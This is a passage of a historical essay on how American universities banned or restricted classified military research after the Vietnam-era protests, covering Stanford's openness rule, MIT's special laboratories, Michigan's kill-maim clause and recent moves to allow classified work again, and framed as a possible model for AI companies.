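# University bans on classified research after the Vietnam-era protests, and whether they offer a model for AI companies

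## Secret military research at American universities before 1969

Between 1967 and 1973, under pressure from Vietnam War protesters, several American universities separated their secret military research from their open academic work. Stanford banned secret research on its campus and gave up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization that Stanford's trustees had founded in 1946. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave up the laboratory that designed guidance systems for the Navy's missiles but kept Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on radar and air defence. Other universities sold, closed or moved their secret laboratories. Some of the companies that train the most capable AI models now do secret government work too, which raises the question of whether any of the universities' arrangements would suit them.

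### What classification does to research

Research is classified when the government has legally declared its process, results or sponsor secret. Only people with a security clearance, which requires a background check, may see the protected part. The government ties each clearance to a need for access, so a scientist cannot earn one on general merit and keep it for life. Chan, Friedman and colleagues (2002), in *In the Public Interest*, a faculty committee's report on MIT's research rules, explained that each clearance had to rest on a particular contract or relationship with an agency, and that getting one could take up to eighteen months. Breaking the secrecy rules is a crime.

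Secret work also needs its own rooms. At Stanford, most of it took place in the Applied Electronics Laboratory, which was guarded. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) quotes William Rambo of the Stanford Electronics Laboratories, who defended the laboratory by saying that anyone could walk into most of the building and that the guard was an unarmed man in his seventies, known for the best coffee on campus. Rambo added that virtually all the faculty and a third of the students held clearances, though that left two-thirds of the students without one. At MIT, the Center for International Studies kept a room of classified files. Its faculty decided during the 1960s that secrecy did real harm to social science and began to phase out the classified work, but the room remained until 1972.

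Secrecy rules also affected students' theses. A thesis is supposed to be a public document, but one based on secret work needed permission to be made public. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which built guidance systems for ballistic missiles, had a "thesis declassification officer" until the late 1960s. Chan and colleagues listed other effects that are harder to see from outside. A department head without a clearance cannot judge the classified work of the department's own staff. An unclassified paper may need government review because one of its authors also does classified work. The government has also occasionally classified the results of open research after the fact, which took control of the results away from the professor who produced them and disrupted students' theses, though the committee called these cases extraordinary.

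Some contracts kept the sponsor or subject of the research secret. For *Scholars and Secrecy*, a Wall Street Journal survey, Carlson (1967) spoke to William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who wanted tighter rules to stop "the contracts that make you lie". Baxter said the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had tried to negotiate contracts that would have required Stanford to deny that the project existed. At the University of Minnesota, a vice president asked the governing regents and the new president, Malcolm Moos, to approve a Pentagon contract whose details nobody could tell them. Moos objected strongly, but the regents approved it. A newspaper later reported that the research concerned methods of interrogating prisoners of war, and the Air Force withdrew the contract, citing a lack of funds.

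Pentagon officials thought critics overstated all this. They told Carlson that a project counted as classified when researchers received access to secret information, and that the researchers could still publish findings that contained none of it. They conceded that the sponsor usually kept a right to review the paper first. This right, now called prepublication review, was spreading beyond classified work. A Stanford official complained that agencies were writing it into ordinary contracts, and called the practice "the backdoor approach to classification."

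The Defense Department refused security clearances to left-leaning scientists, according to the University of Illinois Library's *The U of I and the Defense Department*, and the military demanded the right to scrutinise the curricula of about 200 universities that did classified work.

### How the Second World War brought secrecy to campus

Most of these arrangements go back to one wartime decision. In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, chose a university, MIT, over a military or industrial site to develop microwave radar, which Chan and colleagues describe as a novel idea at the time. MIT set aside 10,000 square feet, expected a staff of 50, and named the project the Radiation Laboratory to hide its purpose. By the end of the war the laboratory filled 15 acres, employed nearly 4,000 people on an annual budget of $13 million, and had produced more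 than a hundred radar systems and devices. All of its work was secret. The Federal Bureau of Investigation checked the staff, who then signed secrecy agreements, and guards controlled visitors.

The secrecy ended after the war, however. MIT soon dismantled the laboratory, and its scientists published what they had learned in twenty-eight volumes, which began to appear in 1947 and served a generation of physicists and engineers as textbooks. Bush had meant the whole wartime system to be temporary. He closed his agency promptly after the war, despite opposition from the Pentagon and the White House (Bridger, 2011, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*).

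Military funding of MIT continued after the war. By 1944–45 the university's research contracts were worth more than thirty-four times what they had been five years earlier, and military planners wanted to keep the relationship. The new Office of Naval Research and other military sponsors paid for the Research Laboratory of Electronics, the successor to MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory. Its programme was mostly unclassified at first, then took on more and more secret work while graduate students still came and went. After the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, the Air Force wanted a full-scale laboratory for air defence, and the electronics laboratory's secret work moved to what became Lincoln Laboratory, in the Boston suburbs.

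### MIT's special laboratories and SRI

MIT called Lincoln and the Instrumentation Laboratory its "special laboratories". Charles Stark Draper, a physicist and engineer, started the Instrumentation Laboratory, the older of the two, in the 1930s with money from the Sperry Gyroscope Company. Draper specialised in gyroscopes, and the laboratory moved from wartime gunsights to inertial guidance, which lets a missile or submarine work out its own position and speed without a compass or any outside signal. It designed guidance for the submarine-launched Polaris and Poseidon missiles. Until 1961 almost all its contracts were military. Then the space agency NASA hired it to guide the Apollo spacecraft to the moon, and its income split about evenly between military and civilian sources. NASA insisted that the Apollo work be unclassified, so the laboratory ran an open programme beside a heavily classified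 one, and the open programme used technology from the classified one.

By the late 1960s, Bridger reports, 98 percent of Lincoln Laboratory's money came from the Defense Department. Its staff studied how to tell an incoming warhead from a decoy, as an anti-missile system would need to do, and built radar that could detect people moving under jungle foliage. Newspapers reported that Lincoln employees had gone to Vietnam to demonstrate the radar.

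The two laboratories accounted for about $120 million of MIT's $214 million budget in fiscal 1968. Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*, published late in 1969, reported that they made up almost 70 percent of MIT's research spending that year. The Pentagon had paid MIT $108 million the year before, more than it paid any other university, and only $17 million of that went to research on the main campus, none of it secret. Time also found that administrators had virtually no control over which projects the laboratories took on.

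Stanford's trustees set up SRI to help the region's economy by doing research for businesses, but it lost money and survived only because the university advanced it about $600,000. A new director pursued defence contracts, and within a few years revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million. By 1965 the government supplied 82 percent of SRI's revenue. The military accounted for 78 percent of that share, or nearly two-thirds of SRI's total revenue. Leslie gives a comparison that students at the time found striking. In 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff and $64 million in contract revenue, while the university had 1,000 faculty members and $76 million in contract revenue. SRI's projects included studies of land reform in Vietnam, surveillance of insurgents in Thailand, and chemical weapons.

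The official national total looks small next to these figures. A Pentagon official told Carlson that of $290 million in Defense Department research contracts at universities in fiscal 1967, only about $34 million involved classified projects. That count must leave out the big separate laboratories, since the Pentagon was paying MIT's two alone about $90 million a year by the end of the decade. On most campuses, secret work was a minor item that a university could drop at modest financial cost, but at MIT and Stanford it supported institutions as large, or nearly as large, as the university itself.

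### The disclosures of 1966 to 1968

Until the spring of 1966, few people outside the engineering departments knew how much of this research was going on. After news broke of covert CIA contracts at other universities, Stanford's faculty and students began asking questions. The administration admitted that the Stanford Electronics Laboratories had been running a CIA-sponsored study of electronic communications and surveillance for eight years, and also held classified contracts with the armed services. On May 2 fifty students and faculty members picketed the administrative offices, complaining that secret contracts violated academic freedom and integrity. Meanwhile, radical groups had been leaking details of SRI's work on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency to the underground press, apparently with help from insiders. In April 1967 Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation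 of the student left, marched on SRI's headquarters and demanded an end to war research there and at the university.

A two-year dispute at the University of Pennsylvania concerned two projects, Spicerack and Summit, which assessed the effectiveness of chemical and biological weapons. Fifth Estate's *Is Chemical Warfare Alive at Columbia?* (1966), from an underground newspaper opposed to such research, reported that the Faculty Senate had voted overwhelmingly against secret research and that the president, Gaylord Harnwell, had let the projects continue anyway. *Focus classified information* (1992), in the student newspaper The Daily Pennsylvanian, also says Harnwell let them continue, and adds that the university had only recently adopted a policy against "unpublishable" research when he renewed Spicerack. Both newspapers tied the work to Vietnam. In the spring of 1967, after some professors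 threatened to wear gas masks to graduation, the university cancelled both contracts, worth $1 million. The work moved to a subsidiary of the consulting firm Booz, Allen & Hamilton, and a Pentagon official complained that it might take a year to get the same quality from another contractor.

More cases came out that autumn. Cornell's faculty learned that the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, which the university owned but left to run itself, had a classified $1.5 million contract to help plan counterinsurgency in Thailand. Cornell's Center for International Studies, which had researchers in Thailand, warned that the project could do lasting damage to the university's teaching and research abroad. In October the faculty voted to recommend cutting ties with the laboratory. The same month Michigan's student newspaper disclosed about $9 million in classified defence projects at the university.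 In one, university scientists flew repeatedly to Bangkok to help develop a reconnaissance laboratory, and nine military officers came to Michigan for a ten-week course (Michigan Daily, 1967). At Princeton police arrested thirty students for blocking a building that the university leased to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a military research corporation with twelve university sponsors. The institute's Princeton branch worked mainly on cryptography. In March 1968 the Princeton faculty approved a report that could end the university's connection with the institute, Glassman wrote in *Vote of Princeton Faculty Could Lead To End of University Ties*.

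### Objecting to secrecy and objecting to military work

These disclosures had force because of the war, and even opponents of secret research told Carlson that feeling over Vietnam had made the issue urgent. But Carlson thought another cause was just as significant, a worry among professors that classified contracts interfered with a scholar's duty to share findings. That worry was older than the war. Around 1952, according to Cornell Alumni Magazine, a substantial number of Cornell's leading scientists pledged to do no secret government research. Harvard had long refused such work in peacetime, though it let individual professors consult on secret projects elsewhere.

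Herbert Spiro, a political scientist at Pennsylvania, made a careful case against secrecy in a letter that The New York Times published as *Secret Research at Universities* (1966). He argued that knowledge at a university develops among colleagues, and that this process suffers when the university has to guard classified material and sort its members by national security standards. He thought scholars were free not to publish their results, so he wanted the safeguard on the "input side" of a contract, meaning that the university should look at what a project demands before work begins, instead of asking whether the results can be released at the end. This answers the Pentagon's point about publication, because a project can produce a publishable paper and still exclude colleagues who lack clearance. Spiro considered opposition to the war a separate and irrelevant issue. He did not object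 to military research itself, but thought that scholars who wanted to do it should move to one of the many other institutions that offered it.

Some critics objected to the subject of the research and cared little about its secrecy. Time reported that radical students at MIT thought a university should shun any research aimed at killing people, while moderates complained of secrecy and of talent drawn away from problems such as housing and pollution. When New York University dropped a $44,000 contract to evaluate chemical weapons, its engineering dean said the project did not fit a university's humanitarian purposes. The Stanford student coalition that occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory in April 1969 demanded an end to chemical warfare and counterinsurgency research "whether classified or not". Bridger sees a generational change from the physicists who built the atomic bomb, who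 mostly treated weapons work as a matter of personal conscience, to the protesters of the late 1960s, who held the institution responsible.

Opponents of secrecy and opponents of military work often voted the same way, which made coalitions possible but hid how much their objections differed. MIT's $17 million of open Pentagon research on campus offended only the opponents of military work. Stanford turned down a contract that was objectionable only for its secrecy. The Agency for International Development, the US foreign aid agency, had wanted help starting a graduate physics programme in Argentina and the right to bar publication of the participants' research. Moving a project off campus could satisfy Spiro completely, but not anyone who thought the project itself was wrong. When Pennsylvania gave up its project, Booz, Allen & Hamilton carried on the work. Columbia made a similar transfer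 in the autumn of 1967, when it handed its Electronics Research Laboratory's classified research to a new nonprofit corporation.

Opponents of a ban also made a moral argument. Thomas Donahue, a Pittsburgh physicist working on a secret project, told his colleagues that much secret research was defensive and that some of it had to be done in a university. He called a complete ban "morally indefensible", and some of the faculty came to agree with him.

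These arguments produced five positions. A university could allow secret research and let its professors take classified contracts. It could ban secret research under an openness rule that excludes any project whose results cannot be published or that is closed to some members of the university. It could keep its laboratory but convert it, moving staff and budget from military to civilian work. It could divest, giving up ownership and control while the laboratory continued as an independent body. Or it could keep managing secret work at a site away from its students.

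## Allowing or banning secret research on campus

Few universities owned a secret laboratory large enough to be worth selling or converting, so most had to decide whether professors could take classified contracts. At Stanford, a faculty committee studied the university's secret research in 1967 and recommended leaving it largely alone, but the faculty senate voted in April 1969 to end it.

### The academic-freedom defence

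After the disclosures of spring 1966, Stanford's president, J. E. Wallace Sterling, demanded a full accounting of classified work on campus, and the academic council, the assembly of the faculty, announced public hearings. William Rambo of the electronics laboratories defended the contracts, as did Frederick Terman, an engineer and former provost who had done much to bring military money to Stanford. Leslie reports that both men argued that academic freedom included the right of individual professors to take on classified research.

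Terman also thought that bans did not work. He pointed out that Harvard had publicly renounced classified research but still let professors do secret projects as consultants or through cooperative programmes with MIT. He said some would call this hypocrisy and others would call it expediency.

The academic council appointed a subcommittee, which spent the next year surveying Stanford's classified projects. It found little evidence that security restrictions had eroded academic values, and it defended full student participation. Keeping students out, it wrote, would be "a most objectionable form of paternalism", because professors would be imposing on students a priority they would not accept for themselves. Because the survey covered only existing projects, it probably missed people who had avoided them or could not join, such as the many students without clearances.

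The paternalism argument also assumes that students know what they are agreeing to. In 2016, a University of Maryland committee began to consider relaxing the university's rules. It collected interviews with two Michigan graduate students who had worked on a jet-engine material for General Electric. The project was unclassified, but the company reviewed publications and foreign nationals could not take part. Both students liked the work. One said that some earlier students had joined without knowing they would have trouble publishing. The other had received no training in handling restricted data, and the team later found that it had not been securing its data properly. Two interviews prove little about students in general, but they suggest that a student can agree to secrecy without understanding it.

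Later defenders of classified research have put more weight on its benefits. In a 2014 memo in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *University Committee Faculty Working Group on Classified Research Final Report* (2014), faculty leader Michael Bernard-Donals wrote that research often starts out classified and later finds wide civilian use, as when military cryptography spread to banking. *Reinstate Classified Research at Stanford*, published in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, returns to Terman's argument and asks about the professor who wants to do classified work out of patriotism. It acknowledges that secrecy prevents some free exchange of ideas, but replies that free exchange depends on the military security that classified work helps to provide.

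### The argument from openness

Opponents argued that a university exists to produce knowledge that other people can read, test and build on, so work closed to most of its members does not belong there even if nobody can show that it does harm. McGeorge Bundy, then dean of Harvard's faculty, told a Senate subcommittee in 1955 that a university's essential freedom "can be contaminated easily" by classified contracts, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *University Refuses Sanction for Secret Research*. *Schools limit research*, The Michigan Daily's 1971 national survey of university rules, quotes Georgetown's president, Robert Henle, as telling students in 1969 that such work was "entirely antagonistic" to the search for truth and to a researcher's duty to report findings to peers.

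This argument rests on a different view of what academic freedom is for. A professor with a secret contract is still free to choose a subject, but colleagues can't check the results and students without clearance can't take part. The argument also weakens Terman's charge of hypocrisy. Harvard was inconsistent only if it meant its ban to keep professors out of weapons work. If it wanted to keep secrecy out of its laboratories and its students' theses, professors could consult elsewhere without defeating that purpose.

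Consulting still left a large gap in university bans on secret research. Collis (1986) reported in *'Star Wars' work draws increasing fire from some* that most universities let professors spend several days a month on outside work that the research rules did not cover. Professors could also take leave to do projects their universities would have refused. Garrett Heberlein, a vice-president at Wayne State University, told Collis that a professor who did secret work and published nothing would lose out on merit pay, promotion and tenure. That penalty would deter young scientists more than tenured ones.

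Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs*, uses the University of Michigan's history to make an argument about money. In 1946 Michigan set up the Willow Run Laboratories in a former bomber factory about fifteen miles from the centre of Ann Arbor, to keep classified military work apart from teaching. It did not let the laboratories' staff join the faculty. In the 1950s a committee of scientists and engineers could not "agree on any basic justification" for the university's involvement. It considered ending the involvement but decided the money was too good to give up. To strengthen ties between the laboratories and the campus, the university then used $250,000 from a combat surveillance contract for faculty research grants. Psychologists recast their studies of stress and group problem-solving as work on surveillance systems, and philosophers adapted their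 theories of logic. Military sponsors called such relabelling "painting projects blue". A ban on secrecy alone would probably not have stopped these grants, because they paid for basic research.

### The occupation of the Applied Electronics Laboratory

On April 3, 1969, Stanford's antiwar groups held a mass meeting and formed a coalition that became known as the April Third Movement. They wanted the trustees to end all classified research at the university and at SRI, and to hold a public meeting on war research. The trustees met on April 8. The next day, students packed a campus auditorium and voted that the trustees' response was unacceptable. That night they occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory.

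The sit-in lasted nine days. The April Third Movement's *AEL Sit-in*, a page of photographs, describes hundreds of students and their allies baking bread and holding "interminable meetings". They opened a child care centre in one laboratory and the Red Guard Book Store in another, and used AEL's print shop to publish a newsletter called *Declassified*.

The occupiers were cautious in some ways. They debated taking the classified files but decided not to touch them, according to the daily summaries in the April Third Movement's *Press Releases from Stanford University News Service*. They also voted against seizing a nearby space engineering building, which aeronautics students and professors were guarding around the clock. Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative group, held a counterdemonstration. When teams of faculty and staff came to take names, the occupiers identified themselves only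 as "The April 3rd Movement". On April 17 the movement declared that the university was incapable of agreeing on research guidelines. The movement said it had therefore written its own and set up a Research Review Board to apply them (April Third Movement, *Historical Archive*).

The occupation ended when President Kenneth Pitzer used emergency powers from the university's judicial council to threaten the occupiers with suspension. He then closed the building to everyone, including its staff, for a week. On April 18 about 8,000 people gathered in an outdoor theatre and voted overwhelmingly to commend the movement for drawing attention to the research. About half pledged to reoccupy the laboratory or otherwise force the administration to act if the trustees had not responded acceptably by mid-May.

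Before the senate met, Joseph Pettit, the dean of engineering, announced that his school would accept no more classified contracts and would end the existing ones as fast as possible. He hoped to head off "repressive" restrictions. Around the same time, the Committee on Research Policy, which had issued the 1967 report, sent the senate draft guidelines against secrecy. On April 24 the senate passed guidelines that in effect banned classified research on campus. Rambo described the mood as one of "near hysteria". About $2 million in contracts at the electronics laboratories no longer qualified, and some of the work and staff soon moved to SRI.

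Leslie mentions no new evidence, between the 1967 report and the 1969 vote, that secrecy had harmed scholarship at Stanford. The faculty changed its position because the pressure on it had changed. It could have given in to other demands, but it chose the one with the widest support. John Walsh, who covered the dispute for *Science*, concluded that radicals and moderates could agree on ending classified research on campus but that it was unclear what else would change, according to a summary in the April Third Movement's archive. In October, a *Palo Alto Times* article listed in the movement's *Faculty Response* reported that Stanford might rescind the ban, but Stanford kept it.

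### What the Stanford rule forbids and what it leaves alone

Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), which the senate last amended in 2016, provides that "no program of research that requires secrecy" may take place at the university. The word "classified" does not appear in it. A project requires secrecy if:

- any part of the documents that establish it is not freely publishable;
- an outside sponsor can reasonably be expected to hold back its results for more than 90 days; or
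- it needs confidential data so central to the work that a member of the group without access could not take a full part in all of its "intellectually significant portions".

The test therefore covers a company's trade secrets as well as government secrets. The university also reviews a project's conditions before the work starts, as Herbert Spiro had asked in 1966.

The rule also keeps amended versions of some regulations that the academic council adopted in September 1967. Students may not start a thesis that is likely to become secret. The university may not accept a contract that stops it from disclosing the contract's existence, its sponsor or the general nature of the work. This rules out the contracts that the law professor William Baxter had complained would "make you lie". Work counts towards promotion only if the whole advisory board on appointments can inspect it.

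The exceptions are narrow but useful to researchers. Some members of a group may consult controlled national security information from elsewhere if it is so remote from the main work that colleagues without access lose nothing. Sponsors may have up to 90 days to review a manuscript, provided nobody expects them to suppress it. Hospitals running a joint clinical study may delay publication for up to 24 months after the last site finishes. The dean of research can approve longer delays, but not where they could hold up a student's thesis. The faculty now treats protecting a student's thesis from secrecy as its own duty, which is nearly the reverse of the 1967 position on students.

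The senate still allowed unclassified military research. The $2 million in newly forbidden work was about an eighth of the $16.4 million in military contracts that Stanford held in 1969. That autumn, graduate students organised a course on Stanford's military funding and compiled a file of about a hundred Defense Department contracts. The Army's chief scientist told them that "basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder." They found that professors and their military sponsors often described the same project differently, with professors describing broad scientific questions and sponsors describing narrower military applications.

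Stanford has since written this indifference to subject into its principles. Under Stanford University's *Principles Concerning Research*, scholars should be free to choose their subjects and to seek support "from any source". Stanford Magazine's *Ties That Bind* quotes a passage under which the university should not allocate resources based on "speculations concerning the political or moral impropriety of the uses" of results. When the faculty debated a ban on tobacco company money in 2007, Bernd Girod, who chaired the Committee on Research, argued that academic freedom could have limits in rare cases and that the openness rule, which the faculty had accepted, was already one of them.

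Disputes over weapons research at Stanford continued after the ban, and the openness rule could not settle them. In 1983 the student senate voted 14 to 3 against a federal proposal to involve the university's synchrotron laboratory, which produces intense X-rays, in research on nuclear weapons and X-ray lasers (The Harvard Crimson, *Stanford U. Up in Arms Over Nukes*). In 2007 sixty faculty members raised concerns about a five-year, $105 million computing programme with the Army. The Committee on Research found no breach because no classified research would be done on campus or by Stanford faculty. It did not address the ethics of military work (Stanford Magazine, *No Conflict Found in Army Agreement*).

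The rule has nonetheless held for more than half a century. The senate changed its title from "Secrecy in Research" to the present one in October 2000. The Committee on Research must review it every year. Stanford University's *Academic Council Committee on Research* page lists the review on the agenda for January 7, 2026, beside that of the policy on nondiscrimination in research. The two policies overlap where secrecy rules exclude foreigners. Under Stanford University's *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy*, the university refuses export-controlled information in fundamental research if the access limits would put a foreign member of the research group at a disadvantage.

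### The rules at Columbia, Harvard and Michigan

Columbia followed in January 1970. Its senate, made up of 78 faculty members and administrators and 23 students, forbade classified contracts and any contract that let a sponsor veto publication. Researchers had a year to declassify existing projects or end them. Only two secret projects remained, so the ban disrupted little research. Two other projects, for NASA, required access to classified information, and a vice-president expected the university to grant them waivers. The Harvard Crimson reported in *Columbia Senate Acts to Prohibit Secret Research* that faculty members could still consult part-time on secret research.

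Harvard's faculty voted in December 1970 to codify the university's long-standing refusal to do classified research, but professors there too could still consult. The limits of this arrangement became clear in the 1980s, when Nadav Safran, director of Harvard's Center for Middle Eastern Studies, failed to disclose that he had taken $152,000 from the CIA for a conference and a book. After colleagues protested, Safran agreed to resign as director but kept his professorship.

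By March 1971, when The Michigan Daily published its survey, it had become common for universities to refuse secret work. Yale, Georgetown, Indiana, Minnesota, Colorado and the State University of New York at Stony Brook refused it, and Pennsylvania had banned new classified contracts on campus. The University of North Carolina refused such contracts in peacetime. Among the large universities in the survey, Illinois and Texas still allowed classified work, though Illinois required that it not impair teaching and research.

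Michigan tried to judge the purpose of the research as well as its secrecy. It had enforced limits on classified research since 1968, and in 1972 it adopted rules with two main parts. The "end-use" or "kill-maim" clause prohibited classified projects that could lead to killing or maiming human beings. The other part required researchers to publish their results within a year of finishing. A Classified Research Review Panel and the faculty's Research Policies Committee had to approve each proposal. Michigan could accept a secret project on navigation, for example, that Stanford would have refused, but it had to consider what each project was for.

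The end-use clause applied only to classified work, so a professor could openly do weapons research that the university would have refused if it were secret. A 1983 proposal would have extended the clause to all research with a "substantial purpose" of destroying or permanently incapacitating people (The Michigan Daily, *Proposed guidelines may hurt researchers*, 1983). The proposal did not become policy, and students were still asking for the extension in 1987.

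### How Michigan dropped its limits

A case about arms control undid Michigan's rules. In 1985 Raymond Tanter, a political scientist and former Reagan administration official, proposed to study how countries might limit weapons without formal treaties. The work involved classified documents, which might have prevented publication within a year, so the university rejected it under its publication rule. Tanter blamed "an outdated policy to prevent faculty members from making weapons for the Vietnam War", but the kill-maim clause had nothing to do with the decision.

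On August 1, 1985 Michigan's regents voted to set up a committee to review the guidelines on classified research, which one regent suggested might be "a product of their time". Over a decade the number of classified contracts had fallen from twelve to two, and those two were worth $368,000 in a research budget of $153 million. But the Reagan administration's missile defence programme, known as "Star Wars", was expected to bring universities about $600 million over five years, and the regents had passed a resolution supporting that research.

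President Harold Shapiro appointed the committee's twelve members, who all wanted to drop the kill-maim clause but disagreed about openness. Nine would have required researchers to publish within a year after their funding ended, while the other three proposed almost no restrictions (Lincoln, 1987). Supporters of the majority report thought the publication requirement would make the old clause unnecessary. One member said that as soon as it became clear a project would be classified, "it will be over". David Hollinger, a historian on the committee, argued that such a rule would leave nothing for a kill-maim restriction to apply to (The Michigan Daily, 1986).

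That reasoning depended on the regents adopting the openness requirement, but they repealed the limit on weapons research without it. Their new policy, approved in April 1987, allowed classified research if its purpose was "clearly in the public interest". For other research, the university would "normally" refuse contracts that unreasonably restricted publication. The regents also abolished the review panel and left decisions to the researchers, department chairs, deans and the vice president for research.

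Academic freedom had gained ground as an argument. The Michigan Daily (1987) quoted one participant who thought that sensitivities were lower than during the war and that people had returned to "more traditional principles", chiefly academic freedom. Daniel Axelrod, a physicist, predicted an "open-door policy" for defence contracts and pointed out that public interest was very hard to gauge. Neil Gerl, of the university's research administration, answered that only the review process had changed, and that the amount and type of research would stay the same unless the faculty changed. Gerl was closer to the truth for more than twenty years, as Michigan's classified projects remained few and had ended by 2011.

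### Which bans held and which gave way

In Wisconsin, both researchers and the state government pressed for looser rules. A 2005 policy barred the university's Madison campus from accepting research with restrictions on openness, including classification, sponsor approval of publications and the exclusion of foreign scholars. The vice chancellor for research could grant rare exceptions for critically important work, or move a project to an acceptable site off campus. In March 2014 the faculty's University Committee asked a working group to review the policy, partly because open records laws and changes in patent law had complicated confidential work. The next month Governor Scott Walker signed a law that let the state's public universities do classified research. According to *Faculty Senate discusses classified research, disability accommodation* (The Daily Cardinal, 2014), the group's recommendations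 included letting faculty members take part in classified research.

The law did not quickly change what happened in Madison. When the University of Maryland committee asked the other members of the Big Ten, a group of large research universities, about restricted research, Wisconsin described its position as "much more of a 'no' than a 'yes'". Restricted research includes unclassified projects with limits on publication or on the participation of foreigners. Of the thirteen universities surveyed, Northwestern did not allow it, Minnesota and Wisconsin allowed it only in very rare cases, and the other ten permitted it in principle, though some did very little. At Indiana, which had refused classified projects in 1971, nobody had yet applied for an exception.

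The universities that did accept secret research had procedures for it. Illinois approved all its national security requests, about one every two months, and had a dedicated facility for classified projects. Purdue had sometimes permitted classified research on campus. Penn State, which in 1986 had let each professor decide whether to do secret research, had classified facilities and required its graduate dean to approve any project that involved students. Minnesota's policy, which dates from 1971, allows exceptions for "compelling" reasons, but the procedure has done much to keep them rare. An official who had dealt with only one exception since 2013 described the six-week process as "not for the faint of heart". The policy also guards against contracts that let the government classify results after the fact.

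The arguments of the 1960s returned in milder form in Maryland. At a town hall, one critic asked whether the university was a public institution seeking the truth or a consulting firm working for clients. Others worried about foreign students and about young professors who needed publications to win tenure. The committee replied that restricted projects were a small share of research elsewhere and that sponsors rarely limited publication severely. It proposed letting the department chair, the dean and the vice president for research weigh each case. When someone asked what would happen if a professor felt an ethical duty to publish against a sponsor's orders, the committee answered that there could be "serious legal ramifications" and that training would explain them.

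The argument changed along with the rules. Terman had defended the professor's right to choose. Administrators in the 2010s mostly treated secrecy as a risk to manage through training, locked rooms and written plans for controlling access. They could argue that secret work, if rare and well run, takes little from anyone else. Supporters of openness could answer that their argument never depended on the number of projects, but the Vietnam War no longer made it urgent.

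Some universities have kept the older position. Brown University's *Openness in Research Policy* still rules out "classified or secret research" without qualification. The University of Oregon's faculty passed legislation on the subject in May 1967, and the university's *Classified Research* (1967) remains a current policy. The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* lets researchers use classified information only off campus and requires related work on campus to stay open. Some universities also still judge contracts by subject. Illinois State University's *Classified Research* rules out contracts for killing, maiming or incapacitating people by military means, as well as contracts that hide their sponsor.

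### Michigan's return to classified work

Michigan has gone furthest in the other direction. It gave up its facility clearance, the government's permission for an institution to hold classified contracts, when its last classified projects ended in 2011. In 2019 the vice president for research, S. Jack Hu, asked the regents to reinstate it for two Navy-sponsored engineering projects. Hu (2019) wrote in *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access To, Management, Handling, and Protection* that the researchers needed classified information but that the research itself would "lead to publishable results". Pentagon officials had defended classified contracts the same way in 1967. Stanford would still have had to ask whether colleagues without clearance could participate fully.

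The University of Michigan's current policy, last revised in 2020, prohibits unreasonable limits on publication but exempts classified research that serves the public interest and does not compromise the university's educational mission. The policy keeps one older restriction, which bars the university from signing a contract that prevents it from disclosing the award's existence, its sponsor or a general description of its purpose.

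In May 2026 the regents considered a new resolution on managing classified information. It gave the decisions to a committee of seven, including the president and the board's chair and vice chair, and required each member to hold or obtain a Top Secret clearance. The 2019 version had required only the lower Secret clearance. *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access to, Management, Handling, and Protection* (Lupia, 2026) bars regents without the necessary clearance from seeing classified material. Their position is similar to that of the Minnesota regents who approved a Pentagon contract in the 1960s without knowing its details.

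The University of Michigan is also planning a $1.25 billion computing centre in nearby Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The university says a 240,000-square-foot facility will serve federal researchers and include classified work, while a separate facility of about 50,000 square feet will be for unclassified research that its staff and students can publish. Construction should begin in late 2027 and operations in 2030. The university points to uses in medicine, energy and climate science, and says the site will hold no nuclear materials and make no weapons.

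The separate academic building answers part of the openness argument, because students and foreign colleagues could work there without clearance. It does not address objections to weapons research itself, and Epperson (2026) reported in *U-M's proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization* that township residents have campaigned against the centre. Rohde also raises a problem of oversight. A committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed the contracts and results at Willow Run, but university officials concede that Michigan will probably not know what Los Alamos is doing in its part of the new site.

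## Keeping the laboratories and changing their work: MIT's attempt

Most of the military money at MIT and Stanford went to off-campus laboratories, which the new openness rules did not cover. In 1969 some of the war's firmest opponents argued that a university should keep such laboratories and change what they worked on. They thought that if a university gave up a laboratory, the staff there would go on doing the same work for the same sponsors, and students and professors would lose what little influence they had. MIT tried a mild version of this plan in the autumn of 1969, but by May 1970 its president had decided to give up one of the two laboratories.

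### The argument against letting go

Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist and critic of the war, was the best-known person to hold this view. He recalled at a conference in 2017 that the campus had split over the laboratories. One side, whose position he called right-wing, wanted to break MIT's formal tie with them, while he and a small group of students wanted to keep it. He expected the laboratories to carry on "exactly as before without visibility" if MIT let them go. If they stayed, people on campus could keep studying them, protesting against them and trying to end their military work.

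Chris Knight, who has written a book on Chomsky's science and politics, published these remarks to dispute them. *Chomsky on War Research at MIT* (Knight, 2017) argues that Chomsky made MIT look more innocent than it was. But Knight's own research supports Chomsky's account that he held this view at the time. *'Campus best place to keep an eye on the military'* (Knight, 2016) cites two newspaper reports from December 30, 1969 that describe Chomsky making the same case, to the dismay of radical students in his audience.

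Those students had a reasonable complaint. Stephen Shalom, an activist at MIT in 1969, has said that most radicals wanted the war research stopped and did not care whether MIT kept or divested the laboratories. If MIT kept a laboratory so that people could protest against it, the weapons work could continue for years during the protest. Secret work could also stay hidden even when the university owned the laboratory. Knight writes that twelve of MIT's leading scientists helped to design the McNamara Line, a planned barrier of sensors, mines and cluster bombs between North and South Vietnam, and that MIT's 1969 inquiry never uncovered their involvement.

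At Stanford, two students on a committee studying the university's relationship with SRI reached a similar position. The acting president, Robert Glaser, had appointed the twelve-member committee in October 1968. After six months, Ann Bauer and Harry Cleaver broke with the majority, and they published a minority report in April 1969. They complained that their colleagues had spent their time on legal ties and on the costs and benefits of each option, when the real connection was the businessmen who helped run both institutions. They wanted the university community to control SRI, with a say for the people its research affected. They would have ended all research for the war in Southeast Asia and all work on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but they did not ask for an end to all military research.

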